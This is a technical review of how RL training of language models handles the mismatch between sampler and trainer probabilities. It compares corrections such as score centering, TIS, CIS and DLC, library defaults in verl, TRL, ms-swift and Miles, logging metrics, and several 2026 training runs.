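Further experiments replaced the random offset with more realistic errors. With an INT8 sampler, score centering did best, and adding TIS or MIS made little difference. With a sampler that received new weights only every 64 steps, combining score centering with TIS or MIS did better than score centering alone, and best overall. PPO and DAPO collapsed with the INT8 sampler but not with the stale one.

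Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base gave similar results on mathematics problems over 800 steps. With an FP8 sampler, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. When the sampler also stored its attention cache in 4-bit floating point, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and TIS 51%. With INT8 arithmetic and a 4-bit integer cache, score centering reached 30%, about half the accuracy of uncorrected training with FP8, while TIS reached 12% and every other method less than 5%.

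Marek and Ryabinin say they struggled to find natural setups in which the mismatch was severe enough to separate the best methods within a few GPU-hours. They therefore made the mismatch worse on purpose and treat the results as a proxy for long runs with a mild mismatch, because a small drift needs more steps to accumulate. They cite Microsoft's report on MAI-Thinking-1 as an example of damage from mild mismatch. Its developers saw runs diverge despite BF16 sampling and efforts to keep the engines numerically close.

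The proxy is plausible, since a larger offset brought earlier collapse, but they did not test it on a long natural run. The responses were also short, at most 512 tokens for the small model and 1,024 for the large one. They claim to have established that drift caused the instability. The experiments support this for heavily quantised samplers, where cancelling the drift was enough, but it is an extrapolation for ordinary BF16 engines. A long run with vLLM and FSDP, like those that collapsed in the VeXact study, would test it directly.

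### Mismatch measured in odds

Token-level TIS applies the same cap to every token. Yu and colleagues, whose measurements linked large logit errors to changes of expert, argue that this treats equal errors unequally. They measure the error in log-odds,

ε = log( p/(1 − p) ) − log( q/(1 − q) ),

which means that the sampler's odds against the token, (1 − q)/q, are e^ε times the trainer's, (1 − p)/p. Since 1/q = 1 + (1 − q)/q, the mismatch ratio is

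k = p/q = p·( 1 + e^ε·(1 − p)/p ) = p + (1 − p)·e^ε.

ε affects the ratio less when the trainer gives the token a higher probability. If ε is 0.5, k is 1.006 for a token with a trainer probability of 0.99 and 1.52 for a token with a trainer probability of 0.2. The factor 1 − p also determines how much a logit error changes a log probability.

Yu and colleagues calculated ε for 12.3 million tokens sampled from Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B in vLLM and rescored in Transformers. Between the most and least certain tokens, the typical size of ε varied by a factor of 1.8, while that of log k varied by a factor of more than 300,000. A given value of ε is therefore about equally unusual at any level of confidence, which is a good reason to put the limit on ε.

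Large values occurred mainly in the mixture-of-experts model, where the size of ε exceeded 1 for 1.13% of tokens, compared with 0.028% in the dense Qwen1.5-14B. Matching the experts for the current token would probably not remove the whole difference. Even where the engines chose the same experts in every layer, the logit errors were spread three times as widely as in the dense model. Yu and colleagues suggest that different choices of expert earlier in the text may still affect these positions.

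### A cap that depends on confidence

Calibrated importance sampling, or CIS, limits e^ε to 1 + λ. Putting this limit into the formula for k gives the cap

p + (1 − p)(1 + λ) = 1 + λ(1 − p).

Yu and colleagues use λ = 2.3. The table compares this cap with the fixed cap of 2 in TIS. The last two columns give the largest difference in odds, e^ε, that each method accepts without reducing the weight.

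| Trainer's probability | CIS cap on k | TIS cap on k | Odds factor, CIS | Odds factor, TIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.023 | 2 | 3.3 | 101 |
| 0.565 | 2 | 2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 2.84 | 2 | 3.3 | 2.25 |

If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.99, TIS reduces the token's weight only when the sampler's probability is below 0.495, a gross disagreement, while CIS does so whenever that probability is below 0.968. If the trainer's probability is 0.2, the thresholds are 0.10 for TIS and 0.07 for CIS, so CIS keeps more of the weight of unlikely tokens. Qi and colleagues had suspected that TIS weakens the gradient from these tokens.

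CIS sets no lower limit. Ratios below 1 cannot make the gradient explode. In a model trained with reinforcement learning, tokens with k above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance of k.

For very confident tokens, the cap is so close to 1 that rounding errors in the stored log probabilities would trigger it. Yu and colleagues therefore keep the factor 1 − p at or above 0.005, which keeps the cap at or above 1.0115. Without this limit, the average accuracy of Qwen1.5-MoE fell from 34.8% to 29.0%.

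### Three mixture-of-experts models

Yu and colleagues trained three models on the 7,473 problems of GSM8K for 87 steps, with three random seeds for each method. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on GSM8K and four other sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
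| Full ratio k | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| TIS, cap of 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| KPop | 33.5 | 36.2 | 69.1 |
| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

CIS had the highest mean for every model, both in these averages and on each of the five benchmarks, but its lead over the next-best method was small. In the averages, the lead was between 0.4 and 0.7 points, about as large as the spread between seeds. In four of the 15 comparisons on individual benchmarks, it was 0.1 points or less.

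The comparison also favours CIS on Qwen1.5-MoE, because Yu and colleagues chose λ and the floor on that model, from values fixed in advance, and left the other methods at their default settings. Every other value of λ they tried on this model gave an average below IcePop's 34.2%. The results on the other two models are a fairer test because λ stayed at 2.3.

The uncorrected run spent no time rescoring responses with the trainer, so its clipped ratio apparently used the sampler's logged probabilities, as in bypass. The runs with token-level corrections recomputed these probabilities with the trainer, which may explain part of the difference.

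Some variations on Qwen1.5-MoE had much larger effects than the choice between good methods. Lowering the TIS cap to 1.13 made TIS act on about as many tokens as CIS does, but average accuracy fell to 8.9%, so it matters which tokens lose weight. Adding a lower limit to CIS, which raised the weight of tokens with small ratios, reduced the average to 6.0%. IcePop removes many of these tokens and did nearly as well as CIS. Sequence-level MIS, which accepted only responses whose overall ratio was between 0.5 and 2, rejected 95% of them, although they were only about 300 tokens long.

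These runs measure accuracy more than stability, because 87 steps were too few for the uncorrected run to collapse. Like TIS, CIS corrects each token only for its own ratio and leaves the text before it uncorrected. The cap in CIS can bring back some drift. Score centering could in principle remove that drift, since its formula works with any weight per token, but neither group tested the combination.

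### Separating numerical error from policy lag

Marek and Ryabinin had found that the best correction depends on whether the sampler is imprecise or out of date. Li and colleagues, who had tracked both kinds of error over 40-step runs, set out to explain this. Let p_now be the trainer's probability for a token at its current weights, and p_old its probability at the weights the sampler used. Then

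log(p_now/q) = log(p_now/p_old) + log(p_old/q).

The two terms on the right sum exactly to the left side. The first is the policy lag, the logarithm of the update ratio r, and the second is the numerical discrepancy, the token log-ratio δ. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.50, and the trainer gave it 0.48 at the same weights and gives it 0.36 at the current weights, the policy lag is −0.288 and the numerical discrepancy is −0.041.

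Li and colleagues first repeated the comparison of corrections on Qwen3-0.6B and Countdown, with three runs each. With an FP8 sampler, score centering reached 46.5% accuracy, the same as on-policy training, while the uncorrected policy gradient reached 26.4%. With a sampler that kept its initial weights for all 40 steps, score centering reached only 12.2%. These runs confirm both parts of the earlier result with different software but the same model, task and learning rate. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026), a follow-up to the method, had appeared by November.

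The size of the mismatch does not explain why score centering worked for the FP8 sampler but began to fail for the stale one. The FP8 sampler's mismatch was a steady 0.02 nats per token, which added up to 8.9 nats over a long response, yet after score centering the gradient had no measurable bias beyond ordinary noise. The stale sampler's total grew by about 0.7 nats per step, and score centering began to fail near step 12, when that total was also close to 8.9 nats.

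### How the lag feeds itself

Policy lag does more damage because the trainer's own updates produce it. Suppose the sampler draws a token that leads to failure with probability 0.2, and training lowers the token's probability in the trainer to 0.02. A fresh sampler would now draw the token rarely, so training would seldom lower its probability again. The stale sampler still draws it ten times as often as a fresh one would, and each draw lowers its probability further. These excess updates increase the lag, which makes the next updates more excessive. When a token leads to success, its probability in the trainer rises above the sampler's, so the sampler draws it too seldom and its probability grows more slowly.

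Let Δ be the total change in the trainer's weights since the last synchronisation, g the correct gradient and η the learning rate. For small changes, the error that score centering leaves is roughly proportional to Δ, so one step gives

Δ_next ≈ Δ + η(g − MΔ),

where the matrix M describes how the lag distorts the gradient. In directions where M is negative, each step enlarges the part of Δ that comes from the error. Numerical discrepancy does not depend on Δ, so it cannot grow through this loop.

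Several measurements support the account. In the stale runs with score centering, the error in the gradient grew almost exactly in proportion to the size of Δ. At step 20, the average lag was −0.66 nats on tokens with a negative advantage and −0.37 on the others. With TIS, the lag was about the same in both groups. When Li and colleagues halved the learning rate, the weights took twice as many steps to change by the same amount, consistent with the formula.

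TIS interrupts the loop by giving a weight of about 0.1 to the token that the sampler draws ten times too often. This works only while the ratios stay fairly close together. On Qwen3-1.7B, the effective sample size of the ratios fell below one half at step 11, and the model trained with TIS began to differ from on-policy models by more than those models differed from one another. A calculation that assumed a bell-shaped distribution of lags had predicted that the effective sample size would fall below one half at step 14. It did so earlier because a few tokens had very large ratios.

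### Opposite results for PPO

PPO did not collapse on stale data in Marek and Ryabinin's experiments, but it ended at 0% accuracy in Li and colleagues' experiments. The two groups used different probabilities in the denominator of the clipped ratio.

Marek and Ryabinin computed PPO's ratio by dividing the trainer's current probability for a token by the probability the sampler had logged. Suppose the sampler drew a token with probability 0.2, the trainer has since lowered it to 0.1, and the response failed. The ratio is 0.5, below the clipping limit of 0.8, so PPO drops the token's gradient and stops pushing its probability further from the sampler's. Li and colleagues instead divided by the trainer's probability just before each batch. In this example that is also 0.1, so the ratio starts at 1 and the token keeps its full gradient. The clip then limits only the change within one batch, however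 old the sampler's weights are.

Li and colleagues made four updates per batch, and Marek and Ryabinin made one. This difference alone probably doesn't explain the failure, because the policy gradient with a single update also fell to 0.2% with the stale sampler.

The explanation is less convincing for quantised samplers, with which Marek and Ryabinin's PPO runs collapsed. Li and colleagues argue that PPO leaves numerical discrepancy outside its ratio, where the clip cannot limit it. That is true when the ratio compares two trainer probabilities, but Marek and Ryabinin's ratio used the sampler's logged probability, so it included the discrepancy. A more likely cause of the collapse is what Hugging Face called phantom clipping, in which numerical error alone pushes tokens past the clipping limit. Running plain PPO with the sampler's weights as its reference would have tested Li and colleagues'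 explanation directly, but they did not report such a run.

### The discrepancy-lag correction

Their own method, the discrepancy-lag correction (DLC), treats the two kinds of error differently:

1. The trainer scores each response with the sampler's old weights, which gives the lag and the discrepancy for every token.
2. Each token's gradient is multiplied by the update ratio r. PPO clipping drops tokens whose ratio has moved too far from 1, measured from the sampler's weights.
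3. The trainer subtracts the sampler's average of this clipped and weighted score, again using the top 128 tokens. This removes the drift due to numerical discrepancy.
4. If the effective sample size of r falls below one half, the sampler receives the trainer's current weights, which resets the lag to zero.

When the sampler's weights are always current, r is 1 and DLC reduces to score centering. The table shows average test accuracy (%) after 40 steps. The sampler kept its initial weights unless a method updated them.

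| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.2 | 33.4 |
| On-policy | 46.5 | 57.6 |
| Score centering | 12.2 | 15.9 |
| TIS | 20.9 | 0.5 |
| TIS with score centering | 32.0 | not reported |
| TIS with resynchronisation | not reported | 36.6 |
| DLC | 31.7 | 51.9 |

On the smaller model, DLC was no better than TIS with score centering. DLC was far ahead on the larger model, but that comparison did not include its closest competitor. No run combined TIS, score centering and resynchronisation, so the result does not show that DLC's particular weighting is necessary.

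Resynchronisation does seem to help. Two of the three DLC runs on Qwen3-1.7B ended below the accuracy of the untrained model when it was left out. The three runs that used it each updated the sampler only once, at steps 20, 35 and 36. Two of them then had at most five steps left, too few to show whether the resynchronisation rule keeps working over a normal training run.

The two failed runs also show a weakness in measuring divergence on the sampler's text. By that measure, both models stayed as close to on-policy training as independent on-policy runs are to each other. On text the trained models generated themselves, about 90% of their divergence from the initial model came from tokens to which the initial model gave a probability below 0.001. A stale sampler almost never generates such tokens, so neither its samples nor corrections based on them can reveal the change.

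Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B once with each method. DLC reached 49.6%, TIS with score centering 51.8% and on-policy training 55.3%. Score centering alone reached 51.4%, even though its divergence from on-policy training was 89 times the normal difference between on-policy runs. The test set had only 64 problems, with eight answers to each, so differences of a few points mean little.

The extra scoring pass makes DLC slow. A DLC step on Qwen3-1.7B took 113 seconds, compared with 53 for TIS and 50 for on-policy training. About 19 of the 113 seconds went to a redundant calculation that better code could avoid. On-policy training was faster and more accurate in this experiment. Its responses had at most 377 tokens, so generating fresh ones took only 6.5 seconds per step. A stale sampler saves time only when generation is slow enough to keep the trainer waiting, as it is with long responses.

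A test closer to real asynchronous training updated the sampler after every step and allowed samples up to four versions old. In one run each, Qwen3-1.7B reached 55.9% with DLC, 52.9% with TIS and 56.8% with on-policy training. Steps took 80 seconds with DLC and 44 with TIS.

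## How training systems measure and handle the mismatch in late 2026

By late 2026 several training libraries could log the mismatch and correct for it, but their defaults differed so much that one might use a response in full while another dropped it. Every correction depends on the sampler's log being right, so the first step is to check that log.

### Checks before any correction

Li and colleagues, who separated numerical error from policy lag, list several errors that have to be fixed in the training setup. One is a sampler that reports different probabilities from the ones it drew from. Yao and colleagues patched a temperature error of this kind in vLLM, and top-p sampling can cause another. With top-p at 0.9, the sampler keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as it needs to reach at least 90% of the probability. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The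 sampler removes the third and draws the other two with probabilities of 0.667 and 0.333. If it logs 0.6 and 0.3 instead, the mismatch ratio k appears to be 1 for both tokens, when it is really 0.9. Even with correct logs, the third token never appears in the data. Hugging Face's training library, TRL, leaves top-p and top-k limits off by default, according to its *GRPO Trainer* documentation.

The trainer also has to score the same tokens the sampler drew. Converting a response to text and back can change them. For example, the model may write "un" and "able" as two tokens, while the tokeniser turns "unable" into one, so the trainer would compute a probability for a token the sampler never drew. The risk is greatest in agent training, because a separate program (the harness) parses each message, runs tools and sends the conversation back for the next turn. *Miles v0.1* (2026), the report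 on a production system built on slime, describes harnesses that reformat tool calls or leave out earlier reasoning.

Miles prevents this with a "token-in, token-out" server, which keeps the token ids, log probabilities and expert choices from each turn and tokenises only new text. The server still has to check whether a message the harness sends back matches the stored one. The strict default compares the role, text, reasoning and tool calls. The loosest setting compares only the role and visible text, so two turns that called different tools can count as the same. The trainer may then train on a history containing a tool call the agent never made.

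Miles can also check that the trainer's weights reached the sampler. It replaces the sampler's weights with random numbers, sends the trainer's weights and compares the two copies. Any weight that the transfer missed still holds a random number, so it shows up as a difference. This check runs automatically only in the developers' own tests.

How the trainer selects responses can also bias training. If it takes whichever responses finish first, short ones take up too much of the batch. The importance ratio can't correct this, because it doesn't include a response's chance of reaching the trainer. Li and colleagues recommend forming batches without regard to the outcome.

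### verl's three policies

verl can keep three probabilities for each token: the one the sampler logged, the trainer's before its first update on the batch, and the trainer's current one. Li traces the scheme to decoupled PPO, a method from 2021 that separates the policy that wrote the data from the policy that clipping uses as its reference.

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.40, 0.44 and 0.506. The mismatch ratio k is then 1.10, the update ratio r is 1.15, and their product is 1.265. If the response succeeded and clipping starts at 1.2, verl's main settings treat the token as follows.

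| Setting | Ratio that verl clips | Separate weight | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled, with TIS | r = 1.15 | k = 1.10 | counts 1.265 times |
| Bypass, PPO loss | r × k = 1.265 | none | no gradient |
| Bypass, REINFORCE loss | none | r × k = 1.265 | counts 1.265 times |

Decoupled mode needs the extra forward pass that bypass mode skips. In bypass mode, the PPO loss has no separate weight because the clipped ratio already contains k, and a second weight would count the mismatch twice. In the REINFORCE version, the weight changes with the model, so the code has to treat it as a constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise the gradient gains a term, log p times the derivative of the weight, that is not part of the policy gradient.

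verl can apply weights to tokens or whole responses, and it can also reject either when a measure of mismatch passes a limit. Li gives "typical" caps of 1.5 to 5 for tokens and 2 to 10 for responses, without experiments to support them.

Some of the rejection limits are inconsistent. The typical limit on a response's average K3 is 0.001 to 0.01. verl also offers K2, which is δ²/2 and nearly equal to K3 when the engines' probabilities are close, but the typical limit on its average is 2.0 to 2.5, at least 200 times higher. A response could pass a K2 limit of 2 even if the engines' probabilities differed by a factor of 7 at every token. The lowest K3 limit, 0.001, may be too strict. Ke and colleagues measured an average divergence of about 0.00075 for Qwen3-1.7B with ordinary engines, so normal variation between responses could push many of them over that limit.

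### Defaults in other libraries

The *Training-Inference-Mismatch* page of the ms-swift library describes four correction modes. Users choose whether to compute the ratio for each token or each response, and whether to truncate ratios above the threshold or mask them. Correction is off by default, and the default threshold is 2. For whole responses, ms-swift uses the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product.

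TRL corrects for the mismatch by default whenever it samples with vLLM. It drops whole responses whose ratio exceeds 3 and sets no lower limit. The documentation also calls token-level truncation the default, but the configuration it lists uses sequence masking. TRL's option for an FP32 output layer is off by default and works only in models with separate input and output embeddings.

Miles offers token-level TIS, with a default range of 0 to 2, and "clip-or-pop", which drops tokens outside that range. Because a ratio can't be negative, only the upper limit has an effect. OpenRLHF, SkyRL and slime had all added TIS by August 2025. SkyRL can now also use IsoExec to make its inference and training engines match exactly for some models.

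The table compares these rules on a 1,000-token response in which the engines assign the same probability to every token except one. It assumes that TRL multiplies the token ratios, as in the original sequence-level method.

| Rule | One token with k = 20 | One token with k = 1/20 |
|---|---|---|
| Token truncation at 2 (ms-swift, Miles) | that token counts 2 times | that token counts 0.05 times |
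| Token masking at 2 (ms-swift, Miles) | that token dropped | that token counts 0.05 times |
| Either sequence mode at 2 (ms-swift) | every token counts 1.003 times | every token counts 0.997 times |
| Sequence masking at 3 (TRL default) | response dropped | every token counts 0.05 times |
| Geometric mean from 0.999 to 1.001 (verl) | response dropped | response dropped |
| Average K3 up to 0.01 (verl) | response dropped | response kept |

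ms-swift's sequence modes do almost nothing at the default threshold. A geometric mean exceeds 2 only if δ averages more than 0.69 per token, roughly 1,000 times the size of the average that Ke and colleagues measured between BF16 engines.

TRL's default suits short responses better than long ones. At 0.00075 nats per token, a response of TRL's default maximum length, 256 tokens, has a typical weight of about 0.83. At 8,000 tokens the typical weight is below 0.003, so most responses would stay under the limit but contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The documentation for TRL and ms-swift gives no evidence for their thresholds of 3 and 2, respectively. The choice of threshold can matter a great deal, as Yu and colleagues found when they lowered the TIS cap.

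Both libraries also offer the DeepSeek-V3.2 mask, which drops unsuccessful responses that have become unlikely under the current model. It is off by default, and Hugging Face gives 0.5 as an example threshold. If the unit is nats per token, the mask would drop unsuccessful responses that are badly outdated or corrupted, but ordinary rounding would not trigger it.

### Reading the logs

Suppose a batch has four tokens, with mismatch ratios of 1.01, 0.99, 1.00 and 20. The sampler might have given the last token a probability of 0.005 and the trainer 0.10. In a second batch the first three tokens are the same, but the last has a ratio of 1/20, for example because the sampler gave it 0.80 and the trainer 0.04. The logs would show these values:

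| Quantity | Batch with k = 20 | Batch with k = 1/20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-ratio δ | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Mean K1 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mean K3 | 4.00 | 0.51 |
| Trainer's perplexity divided by sampler's | 0.47 | 2.11 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 99.8 | −0.25 |
| Effective sample size | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Share of tokens above a cap of 2 | 25% | 0% |
| Mean distance of k from 1 | 4.76 | 0.24 |
| Largest size of δ | 3.00 | 3.00 |

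In the first batch, the last token accounts for 20 of the total weight of 23, or 87%. A cap of 2 lowers its share to 40% and raises the effective sample size from 0.33 to 0.89. The cap doesn't reduce the mismatch itself, so developers who want to monitor it should calculate the effective sample size from the uncapped ratios.

The share of capped tokens in the second batch is zero. Yet its kind of disagreement deserves more attention than the first batch's, because a sampler often draws tokens it gives high probability. In the example, it would draw the second batch's last token 160 times as often as the first's. *LongCat-Next* linked collapse to tokens of this kind.

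Two of the estimates in the table are negative, although true divergences cannot be. The sampled ratios average 1 only over many draws, so small batches can give impossible values. For the same reason, the shortcut formula for effective sample size, 1 / (1 + chi-squared divergence), gives 0.01 for the first batch instead of 0.33.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Its logarithm is the average negative log probability per token, so the gap in log perplexity between the engines is the same quantity as K1 and has the same weakness. ms-swift also logs the largest and smallest gaps among responses, which helps find a bad response but not a single bad token in a long one.

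In a large batch, an outlier can have little effect even on the average K3. If a single token in a million has a ratio of 20 and the rest match exactly, the average K3 is 0.000016 and the effective sample size is 0.9996. Only the maximum reveals the outlier, but it tends to rise with the number of tokens, so it is comparable only between batches of similar size.

The effective sample size is also a poor measure of small errors spread over many tokens. If the errors in Qwen3-1.7B were roughly bell-shaped, the measured divergence of 0.00075 would correspond to a token-level effective sample size of about 0.998, yet training that model with the default engines collapsed in tests by Ke and colleagues. Li and colleagues use a warning level of one half for stale weights, and their evidence comes from short runs. According to their paper, another method, VCPO, scales the learning rate by the effective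 sample size.

The same label can also refer to different quantities. For whole responses, verl calculates the chi-squared divergence from the product of the token ratios, while ms-swift uses their geometric mean. For the 1,000-token response with one ratio of 20, the squared ratio is 400 in verl and 1.006 in ms-swift. In bypass mode, verl's measures compare the sampler with the trainer's current weights, so they also include the effect of recent updates. The VeXact study found that KL estimates based on the update ratio alone can miss an early failure.

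Miles logs the ratio before capping, the share of capped tokens, and the ratio's average distance from 1. TRL's documented metrics don't include a measure of the mismatch. Its "kl" entry compares the model with a separate reference model, and is reported only if the user has turned on a penalty for moving away from that model.

### What recent runs used

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, describe training a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters to work as a team of agents. They reduced the mismatch in several places at once:

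- A single engine both samples and trains, with one copy of the weights, so there is no weight transfer and no lower-precision copy for sampling.
- The output layer computes its logits in FP32 in both roles.
- The trainer reuses the expert choices recorded during sampling. The routers select experts in FP32, and their weights stay frozen.
- A token-in, token-out server keeps the original token ids and the sampler's log probabilities.
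- The learning rule is CISPO with a cap of 5 on the importance ratio.

Sampling and training still use different kernels, so their probabilities don't match exactly. The shared engine also has to stop generating while it trains. Rollouts could last more than five hours and continue across several updates, and the developers set no limit on how old the data could be. Freezing the router doesn't keep the choice of experts constant, because the router's inputs change as the rest of the model learns.

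Over the 200-step run, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Zarov and colleagues report that they did not need IcePop. The combination was evidently sufficient here, but it's impossible to tell from one run which measures mattered.

Miles's developers made different choices when they trained GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model, on terminal tasks. They used 32 GPUs to sample and 32 to train, so that generation could continue during training. The sampler stored its weights and attention cache in FP8, while the trainer kept its weights in BF16. The developers corrected the ratios with TIS and left expert replay off. *Miles v0.1* argues that replay may help little in asynchronous training, where the mismatch has many other causes. It reports a median step time of 263 seconds over the first 30 measured steps, but 30 steps are too few to rule out the late collapses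 seen in other runs.

Replay also takes memory. Miles stores each expert choice as a 32-bit integer, so the record for a 32,000-token response from a model with 60 layers and eight experts per token takes about 60 MB. The GLM-5.2 run kept up to 128 responses in progress, and 128 records of that size would take nearly 8 GB. *T1* (2026), which also describes training an agent for terminal tasks, does use replay and token-in, token-out handling, but unlike Avalon-M1, it leaves the router trainable.

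Miles also has a mode in which the engines agree exactly, but sampling is slower. So far it supports only two dense models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, and rejects all others. After generating a response, the sampler scores it again in a single pass and reports those probabilities instead of the ones it computed token by token. A reported difference of zero therefore shows that the sampler's scoring pass matches the trainer's. It proves that the trainer matches the distribution the tokens came from only if token-by-token generation also gives identical results. *Miles v0.1* says this is true of the attention kernel.
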